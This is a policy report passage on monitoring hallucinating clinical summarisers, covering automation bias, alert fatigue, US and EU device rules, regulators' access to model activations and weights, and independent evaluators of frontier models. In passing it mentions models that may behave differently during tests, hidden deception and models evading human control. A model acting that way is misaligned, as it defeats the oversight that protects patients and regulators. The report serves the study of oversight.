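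A warning can undo some of this damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the coloured light, because the same physicians saw both kinds of information.

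The ratings in this trial were averaged across three language models from different families. They didn't use ChatGPT's activations, so a hospital could set up a similar system today.

### Doctors who ignore warnings

Hospital software has long warned doctors about drug allergies, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, cites a study of two university hospitals in which physicians overrode 1,183 of 1,302 allergy alerts, or 91%. Overriding an alert is often reasonable, because many are too unspecific to be useful, but it can become a dangerous habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to overlook the alerts that could prevent harm, a problem known as alert fatigue.

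The invented penicillin allergy would make this worse. Once it is in the woman's record, the prescribing software, which is separate from the language model, may raise a false alert whenever a doctor orders a related antibiotic. If no one catches the error, these alerts could continue for years.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested warnings from a language model on a much larger scale. It built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert interrupts until the clinician acknowledges it. The tool looks for clinicians' errors and works from text alone, but it also has to get a busy person to respond.

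*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits, comparing clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with clinicians who did not. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes.

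The warnings had much less effect at first. In the opening weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. (The software recorded alerts for clinicians without the tool but didn't display them.) Penda then kept the same model but made the system faster, adjusted its thresholds and coached clinicians individually. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

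*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that measured outcomes for 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes better with the tool.

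The effect was small even though the advice was usually sound. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. A probe that raised the AUROC by a few points would not make clinicians follow sound advice. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit, since few patients in either group had a bad outcome.

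### Explanations and false hope

One possible remedy is to explain each warning, so that doctors know which ones to take seriously. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued against relying on such explanations, because the techniques that produce them fail in ways that can mislead decisions about individual patients. For example, a heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a model but not what the model detected there, and a doctor may assume a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the output. They recommended rigorous validation instead, and cautioned against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

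This argument applies fully to tools that translate activations into words, because their descriptions can be fluent and wrong. It applies much less to a probe's score, which is a prediction that a hospital can validate by counting how often the flagged sentences turn out to be false.

Later evidence on explanations is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested different explanation formats on radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* gives the main results from 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of alternative diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. The model wrote these explanations as ordinary text, so they required no access to activations. They can help even if they don't describe how the model reached its answer,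 because a radiologist can check each step against the image. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, found that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a virtual workshop on explaining AI systems in March 2025, as part of AI Airlock, its programme for studying regulatory problems with real products. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, people from the health service, industry, universities and government discussed OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. They considered written statements of how the system works, step-by-step accounts of a recommendation, and charts showing which words or facts most influenced it.

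Participants thought clinicians need to know why a system produced a particular output, while regulators need to know how it behaves overall. They warned that too much detail could reduce confidence and too little could encourage blind trust. They favoured a short summary with more detail on request, and wanted explanations to state what information was missing. One participant asked how anyone would know which of two AI models was right if they disagreed. A doctor who sees a confidently worded summary and a warning from a monitor would face the same question.

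The MHRA workshop was a structured discussion, although the agency calls it a simulation. Nobody measured whether an explanation changed a decision, and the agency says the findings are not its formal policy. The findings are best treated as ideas to test. Basu and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators require evidence that such tools help people detect and correct errors.

### What a warning should state

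A doctor would learn very little from a risk score of 0.91 beside the penicillin line. A better warning would be: "No entry supports a penicillin allergy in this patient. The only mention is in her mother's history. Ask the patient before changing the antibiotic." AI Consult similarly gives a reason and a suggested action with each colour. A probe can't produce such a warning because its score contains neither the evidence nor the remedy, so a checker that reads the record would have to supply the family history.

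The warning also has to arrive before the doctor commits to a decision. Penda first considered running its checks when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse, so Penda ran the checks when a clinician finished filling in a field instead. The hospital's software should therefore warn the doctor when the summary opens. It could also stop anyone from copying the disputed line into a discharge letter until someone resolves the dispute, which might have prevented the mistake with Annie.

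Hospitals also need to be careful about how they present the absence of a warning. Penda added the green tick because clinicians kept waiting to see whether an alert would appear. But when physicians reviewed visits that ended with a green result for treatment, they found treatment errors in 34% of them. A hospital should show that its monitor is running without suggesting that an unflagged summary is correct.

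Only serious and well-supported warnings should interrupt the doctor. Software can recheck weaker warnings against the record, and a pharmacist or another staff member can review any that remain unclear. The device maker needs to know how many warnings staff confirmed, dismissed or left unresolved, because a sudden change could mean a model update has broken the monitor. Whoever trains the probe needs the confirmed errors. A regulator could ask for the share of serious warnings that nobody resolved, much as Penda tracked its red alerts, but would have little use for individual scores.

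A hospital could first run the monitor without showing doctors its warnings, and check what it flags. It could then show the warnings to half of its doctors, chosen at random, and compare how many errors from the summaries reach prescriptions and discharge letters in each group.

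## What do medical-device rules already require?

A hospital could run that trial at any time. Any legal duty to monitor the summariser depends first on whether it counts as a medical device, and in the United States it may not. The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which from August 2028 will impose many duties on most medical devices that use AI. Three of the Act's clauses on access come close to covering activations.

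### Which software counts as a device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 narrowed that definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the Act excluded software for hospital administration or electronic patient records, and software that only stores, transfers or displays certain data. The Act also excluded some clinical decision support software, which shows a health professional information about a patient or recommends a diagnosis or treatment. One condition for this exclusion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations.

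The summariser that invented the penicillin allergy could plausibly fall outside the device definition under these exclusions. It shows a doctor information from the patient's records and recommends nothing, and the doctor could open the records to check any line. The doctor on duty had no time to do so, but the condition is about whether a professional is able to check. A version that also recommended an antibiotic without giving a reason would be harder to exclude. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in 2026, and the Congressional Research Service cites the revision as an example of a "somewhat deregulatory approach". More products will probably fall outside the definition as a result.

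The same condition could discourage companies from adding monitors. A doctor can review a warning that quotes the entry about the mother's allergy, but nobody on the ward can examine the activations behind a bare probe score of 0.91. It's uncertain how the FDA would treat such a score, but companies would have a reason to leave it out if they feared it would cause the summariser to be regulated as a device.

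The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI products as medical devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. But by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, it did not appear to have authorised any that use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in September that no device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. The nearest was an app for patients made by RecovryAI, which the FDA gave "breakthrough" status in March. That status speeds up a review but does not permit sales. If the US added a rule on activations to its device law today, the rule would cover no authorised language models and would not affect systems like Stanford's ChatEHR.

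Industry wants to keep the current boundary between devices and other tools. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include vendors of the underlying models, device makers and health systems, asked the FDA not to treat tools as devices if they fall outside the legal definition. The request is legally sound because the FDA can't extend its own authority, but it means the products hospitals use most get the least FDA scrutiny.

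### FDA guidance on AI devices

Software that counts as a device goes into one of three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in Class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market after their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Makers must also report harmful incidents. The whole system relies on a device staying much the same after the FDA has reviewed it, which is unlikely when the software is built on a model that the vendor keeps replacing.

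In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit and how they should manage those devices over their lifetimes. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, though it is often cited as settled policy. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents the agency would publish if it had the resources. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version had moved up to the top priorities for the year ending September 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

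Even final guidance would not be legally binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Companies usually follow guidance anyway because it indicates what reviewers will accept, but a vendor that never applies to the FDA doesn't have that reason to follow it.

A device maker that expects to update its product can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA, describing the planned changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued guidance on them in August 2025.

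Under a plan for the summariser, the device maker might run each new version of the vendor's model on 2,000 stored records that clinicians have already checked. The maker would switch to the new version only if no more than 1.5% of the summary sentences contained a hallucination and the monitor still caught at least 80% of them with a specificity of 99%. If the monitor failed, the maker would retrain it and repeat the test. This would catch the failures that Duan found in probes after model updates. But the guidance can't oblige the vendor to give the device maker advance notice, time to use both versions side by side or, if the monitor is a probe, activations from the new version.

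The FDA knows less about how devices perform once they are in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure that performance, with replies due in December. Congress has also told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after sale. The FDA's request imposes no duties, and a year later The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* still described the work as preliminary.

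That article, an opinion piece by Michael Craige, is mainly about a separate rule for health-record software. The rule, finalised in late 2023, requires developers of certified health-record systems to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool they supply, including its training data, performance, any outside validation and update schedule, and to assess the tool's risks. In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping both requirements, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit. The proposal was not final when Craige wrote in August.

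Craige argues that the department has misjudged who uses the information. Few doctors read it at the bedside, but hospitals need it to compare products and check the ones they have bought. That seems right, and it would also apply to monitors, since a hospital can't interpret a vendor's risk score without knowing how the vendor validated it. The disclosures Craige describes don't include activations, so repealing them would not reduce access to activations. But the move to repeal them suggests that the department is unlikely to demand more intrusive access soon.

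### The device master file

Suppliers have long been able to give the FDA secrets without showing them to the device maker. For example, a company that makes a special plastic for heart valves and won't reveal the recipe can send it to the FDA in a device master file. The company then gives the valve maker a letter, to include in its application, that allows the FDA to consult the file. The FDA reads the file when it reviews the valve and takes any questions about the recipe to the supplier. It does not approve the plastic in general.

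The FDA is considering this arrangement for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. In August 2026, it announced a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the paper asks 26 questions and that master files for foundation models are one of its main topics. The FDA lists limited visibility into other companies' foundation models among the risks, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

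A vendor could use such a file to describe how it trained the model, how often the model invents facts when a patient's records are sparse, and how well any internal monitor detects those inventions. The FDA could compare those results with the device maker's own. This is the most practical US channel available between vendor and regulator, and it would avoid many disputes over trade secrets.

A vendor's file would do much less for the device maker. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorise a model for use in any device, and that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. If the file showed that the model often invented allergies when summarising short records, the FDA could ask for more tests on short records. The device maker, who writes the instructions to the model and the warnings to doctors, might never learn the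 reason. A file also documents one version of a model, and would not show what happened inside the model when it wrote a particular summary.

The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, according to the law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the paper does not address whether its ideas fit within the FDA's existing legal authority. That authority matters if the FDA wants to require master files instead of inviting them. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the feedback will probably help shape what the FDA expects on evidence, oversight after sale and changes to products. The FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes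 as offering competing advice.

### What the AI Act requires of medical devices

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems on top of existing EU device law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the combined text as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

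A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of such devices to meet this test. The main exceptions are low-risk devices that their makers certify themselves. The UK regulator listed Annie, the tool that invented a diagnosis of diabetes, in its lowest risk class. The high-risk rules probably wouldn't apply to a product in the same class under EU law.

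The Act calls the device maker the "provider" and gives it most of the duties. Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked and identify risks. Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets minimum log contents for certain biometric systems but not for medical ones, and it does not mention activations.

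If a hospital used an 80-layer model to produce 46,000 short summaries in six months, logging every activation would take about 18 terabytes. Logging the exact input, the output and the model version would take much less space and let the vendor recompute the activations. But the logging clause does not require the vendor to keep old versions of the model.

Article 13 requires the device maker to give hospitals clear instructions, including the system's accuracy, its known limits and, "where applicable", any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to detect unexpected performance, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. A monitor that warned the doctor about the penicillin line would help meet this requirement, and so would a checker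 that compared the summary with the records. The Act leaves that choice to the device maker.

Under Article 72, the maker must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. This duty may give device makers their best reason to ask for activations, because it lasts as long as the device is in use. But it, too, specifies a result and not a method, and makers could satisfy it by having clinicians check sampled summaries. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by September 2027. If the Commission used the template to ask for evidence about errors that repeated sampling misses, many device makers would have to consider probes.

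### Three clauses on access

Three clauses go beyond documents and logs.

| Clause | Who gets access | What they get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 25(4) | The device maker | Information, capabilities, technical access and other help from its suppliers | A written agreement must specify what the maker needs to comply with the Act |
| Article 74(13) | The national authority | Source code | Access is necessary, and tests based on the maker's data and documents have failed to settle the matter |
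| Annex VII, point 4.5 | The notified body that assesses the device | The trained model, including its relevant parameters | Access is necessary, and all other reasonable means have failed |

Article 25(4) is the most important for a hospital that uses a rented model, because it is the only one that involves the vendor. It requires the device maker and its suppliers to agree in writing on the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". The 2026 version names AI models among the things that suppliers provide and allows fines for breaches. For large companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

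The new fines apply to "providers and operators". A vendor of a general-purpose model is a provider under the Act's definitions, so the fines appear to apply to it. It is less clear whether they apply to a company that supplies a narrower model, because the definition of an operator does not mention suppliers.

Whether technical access includes activations depends on what the device maker needs in order to comply. A maker could argue that it can't oversee the summariser or monitor its accuracy without a probe. The vendor could reply that repeated sampling and comparison with the records are enough. The vendor has the better argument so far, since nobody has shown that activations add much to good output-based monitors on the leading commercial models. The clause also refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which does not yet include activation monitoring for clinical errors.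 If later studies showed a clear benefit, the clause could require access without any change to the law.

Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. If the terms covered token probabilities, monitoring scores and notice of updates, device makers would not each have to negotiate alone with a much larger vendor.

Article 25(2) applies when a company turns someone else's general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then offer help that includes "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", but it can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) has no such exemption.

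Article 74(13), on access to source code, did not change in 2026. It applies to medical devices, and the authority that already supervises them is in charge. Source code describes the steps a model carries out, but it would be of little use for examining activations, which also depend on the weights and the input. An authority might argue that "source code" includes the weights, but Annex VII mentions trained models and their parameters separately, which suggests that it does not. The authority also has a broader right under Article 74(12) to documents and to the data used to train and test the system, if necessary through remote access.

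Point 4.5 of Annex VII gives the broadest access, because it lets a notified body, an organisation that assesses products before sale, ask for the "training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters". The notified body could use these to compute any activation, so this is white-box access. The amended Article 43(3) applies point 4.5 and rules on periodic audits to medical devices.

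But the notified body deals with the device maker, and a maker that rents its model has no weights to hand over. The clause does not specify who must provide them. The best solution is to read it together with Article 25(4), so that the contract requires the vendor to give the notified body access if needed. Without such a term, the device maker could be unable to finish its assessment.

The notified body must also try everything else first. For the penicillin summariser, that would mean testing it on records with known contents, asking the maker for more evidence and perhaps running its own tests. These would show how often the model invents allergies, which is probably enough to decide whether the device is safe to sell. The notified body might reach the last step if it suspected that the model behaved differently during tests, because more tests would not settle whether it did.

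### The 2028 date and the dispute over devices

The high-risk rules, including these clauses, will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. For high-risk systems outside regulated products, such as those used to assess creditworthiness, the date is now 2 December 2027. The EU delayed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

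Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to devices already on sale by August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a company sold its summariser in July 2028 and the vendor replaced the model in October, the company might argue that its own design had not changed. That argument would be hard to accept, since the model writes every word of the summary, but the amendment doesn't address this case. If an authority accepted it, many hospitals would have devices that kept changing without ever coming under the new rules.

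The European Parliament wanted to take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk system and apply the AI requirements through device law alone. Negotiators rejected this in the deal they reached on 7 May 2026, though they agreed to a similar change for machinery. The trade association MedTech Europe objected in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that device law already sets rigorous requirements, and that adding the AI Act brings complexity and paperwork without improving safety. It warned that patients could wait longer for new technology.

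The complaint about paperwork is fair where both laws require much the same thing, such as a plan for monitoring after sale, though the Act already lets makers combine those plans. MedTech Europe's statement is less convincing on access, because it cites nothing in device law that could replace Article 25(4). Without that clause, a small device maker would have to rely on its own bargaining power to get information from a much larger vendor.

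The clause may be changed or removed before 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must decide where to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act for devices and other regulated products, if the laws for those products give equal or better protection. Those articles include the rules on logging and human oversight, as well as Article 25, but not the rules on monitoring after sale or the authorities' access to source code. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent, as Taylor Wessing explains. MedTech Europe is now focusing on that proposal.

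The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, which regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Those regulations contain nothing about activations. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported in October 2026 that British and American officials were discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI. The MHRA's workshop on explanations produced ideas but no formal policy.

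### What an inspector could obtain about the penicillin line

Suppose the woman with pneumonia learns of the error and complains to a regulator. In the US, the FDA might first have to decide whether the summariser is a device. If it is, the agency could look at the maker's application, any incident reports and any master file about the model that the vendor had chosen to submit, but it would have no record of the activations.

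In the EU after August 2028, an inspector could ask the device maker for its logs, test data and technical documents. These might contain the exact records and the summary, and show which model version wrote the summary. Somebody would still have to run that version again to find out what the model computed at the word "penicillin". The vendor could do this if it had kept the version, and a notified body could do it if it had obtained the weights. The AI Office has a stronger power to order companies to give it access to certain AI systems, but the amended Article 75 excludes systems related to medical devices. Its powers over general-purpose models are separate and do not depend on medical use.

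None of these American, European or British device rules expressly requires anyone to read activations while a device is in use. A European device maker may decide that it needs activations to meet its duties, and Article 25(4) then gives it a legal basis for requesting them. Apart from that article, the duties fall on the device maker, and a vendor that makes no devices has few obligations under device rules beyond what it agrees to in a contract. The vendor can also refuse to supply device makers.

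## What access can authorities demand outside medicine?

A vendor that sells a general-purpose model in the European Union can't lawfully refuse an inspection by the European Commission, though it can refuse to supply device makers. The Commission's power comes from the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which apply whether or not anyone builds a medical device on the model. US laws on advanced AI give authorities much less power, and outsiders who examine American models mostly do so on terms the vendors have accepted.

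### The Commission's power to inspect models

Article 92 of the AI Act gives this power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model to check whether the vendor is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The office can choose to start with a "structured dialogue" about the vendor's own tests and safeguards.

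The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists six forms of access that such a request can cover. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The six forms would reveal very different things about the invented penicillin allergy.

| Form of access | What an evaluator could learn about the penicillin line |
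|---|---|
| Programming interface | How often the allergy reappears when the model summarises the same records again |
| Internal access | What the vendor's own staff and tools can find out |
| Source code | How the software runs the model, but not what the model computed |
| Model weights | Every activation, after running the model on the same records |
| Hosting infrastructure | Activations on the vendor's machines, if the evaluator can read their memory as the model runs |
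| Inspecting and modifying the "system state" during use | Probably activations, and the effect of changing them |

The regulation does not mention activations. Its closest phrase is access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Activations fit this well because they are the model's internal state while it works. A vendor could argue that the phrase means the files and memory an AI agent uses, but that would rarely matter, because anyone with the weights and the input can compute the activations. The regulation's list is also open-ended, and may include any access the vendor's employees have.

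The Commission can set minimum technical requirements for access, including its speed, and vendors must not impose constraints that seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require a vendor to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for a dishonest vendor to identify test questions and prepare special answers.

Several rules protect the vendor. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission would need a reason to ask for weights if it could answer its question through an ordinary interface. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with vendors over at least the previous 12 months and check their security arrangements. The experts must keep what they learn confidential. A vendor can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or skills, and the Commission can end the appointment.

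If the case leads to proceedings for a fine, the Commission generally may not disclose business secrets in the documents it has collected. It can require the vendor to mark the secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the vendor doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can still disclose a secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the owner a chance to object.

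### What this means for a hospital

A single invented allergy would not justify an evaluation under Article 92. But the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health, so a flaw that produced false allergies in hospitals across Europe might qualify, at least if it came from one of the most capable models. A device maker could also lodge a complaint as a "downstream provider" (a company that builds on someone else's model), but it would have to allege that the vendor broke the Act, and an incorrect summary is not in itself a breach. If the complaint led to proceedings, the Commission would have to hear the device maker's views before deciding to close them without a fine.

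The Commission can use this power for its own evaluations, but it doesn't give hospitals live monitoring. The regulation provides for real-time information through a programming interface, but this information goes from the vendor to the Commission, which decides how and for how long the vendor must send it. Nothing requires the Commission to pass activations or warnings on to a hospital, and the confidentiality rules would make that difficult. The device maker would still have to rely on its contract with the vendor, with whatever help the AI Act's rules for medical devices provide.

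Even so, by adopting the regulation, the EU has shown that a law can specify deep access to a model without forcing the vendor to publish its secrets, which disproves one objection to a medical rule. The regulation applies to the same vendors whose models hospitals rent, but it's too early to tell how well its safeguards work in practice.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is much vaguer. It asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. A vendor could call six days with a text interface appropriate, and an evaluator looking for hidden deception could reasonably disagree. Researchers have proposed a scale of access levels to make such terms precise. The Commission's regulation also uses "appropriate", but it adds examples and gives a public authority the final decision, subject to court review.

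### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies verify what they claim. But the law firm Akerman has pointed out that neither state yet has a clear way to check that a developer follows its plan. Neither law provides for an auditor to examine the model, so both largely leave open how much access an auditor would get.

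Illinois went further in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The annual audits begin in 2028 and check whether developers follow their published safety plans.

The vendor's plan limits how deep an audit of this kind can go. If the plan promised to monitor activations for signs of cyberattacks, an auditor would have good reason to ask for evidence that the monitor worked, but would have little reason to ask about activations if the plan relied only on checking outputs. A rule like this could discourage vendors from promising internal monitoring, since each promise would give the auditor something else to inspect.

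### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes into more detail about access. It would require annual audits of large frontier developers and closer supervision of very large ones. A developer would count as very large if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. A very large developer would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months.

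The verifier would get timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. "Systems" probably includes the running model, so a verifier could ask for activations if it could show that it needed them. But the two sides could dispute this, because the bill's access clauses don't mention activations or weights, even though the bill defines model weights and requires developers to plan for protecting them.

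The limits on how auditors work may matter more than what they can see. In the ordinary annual audit, a developer could restrict note-taking and copying, and make auditors review material on its premises. Under those conditions, an auditor would end up checking the developer's tests instead of doing its own. It could read the developer's report on a probe or watch an employee run it, but training an independent probe would be much harder, because that requires saving thousands of activations and running software on them.

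The rules for licensed verifiers are better because they require security measures to be "narrowly tailored" and the verifier's report to describe any material limit on its access. Describing those limits takes almost no effort and helps readers judge how far to trust the conclusions. A finding of no problem with the summariser is much weaker evidence if the verifier had only a text interface than if it could examine the model's activations.

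The developer would publish each report with redactions and explain why it made them. If federal or state law officers thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the Commerce Department official in charge of the system to review it, and that official would have 30 days to decide.

None of this would help the woman with pneumonia, because the bill is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading human control. A model that added false allergies to 10,000 patients' records could do a lot of harm without meeting that definition, because the harm would be spread across many separate incidents and a mistaken summary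 isn't on the list.

The bill, H.R. 9925, is also far from certain to pass. Its sponsors from both parties introduced it in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the bill's outside reviews. But Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by 17 September none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

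Passing the FRONTIER Act could also remove some existing rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. If the bill displaced the Illinois audits, its own access clauses would matter even more.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

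AI companies have begun to give outsiders access voluntarily. In September 2026, leaders of several frontier AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company and watch it train, test and use its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's, but says no standards exist yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

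A commitment to give evaluators access "comparable to an employee's" is hard to define because employees need different kinds of access. A researcher who trains probes needs to read activations, but an accountant does not. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) argues that the value of such commitments will depend heavily on implementation, including whether evaluators get the access and resources they need and whether anyone acts on their findings.

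More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose what access they were given, and have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may find the last condition difficult to meet. It helps businesses adopt AI, and both it and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion each in evaluation capacity.

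Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" and OpenAI had agreed that they should have editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. One person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risks.

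Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new evaluators need its approval for their reports until they are more familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports and said that it normally cuts confidential details, and that evaluators are free to disclose when the cuts are large.

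Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require that certain sensitive findings be redacted.

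METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, shows how much such redactions can remove. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers got little of the basis for METR's conclusion. But METR also stated publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the arrangement did not stop it from publishing an unwelcome finding.

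A hospital could accept redactions of that kind if it trusted the evaluator, because it would not need to know which layer a probe reads or what its weights are. But the hospital would need to know that the probe missed 40% of invented allergies when the records were short, so a vendor should not be able to redact that result.

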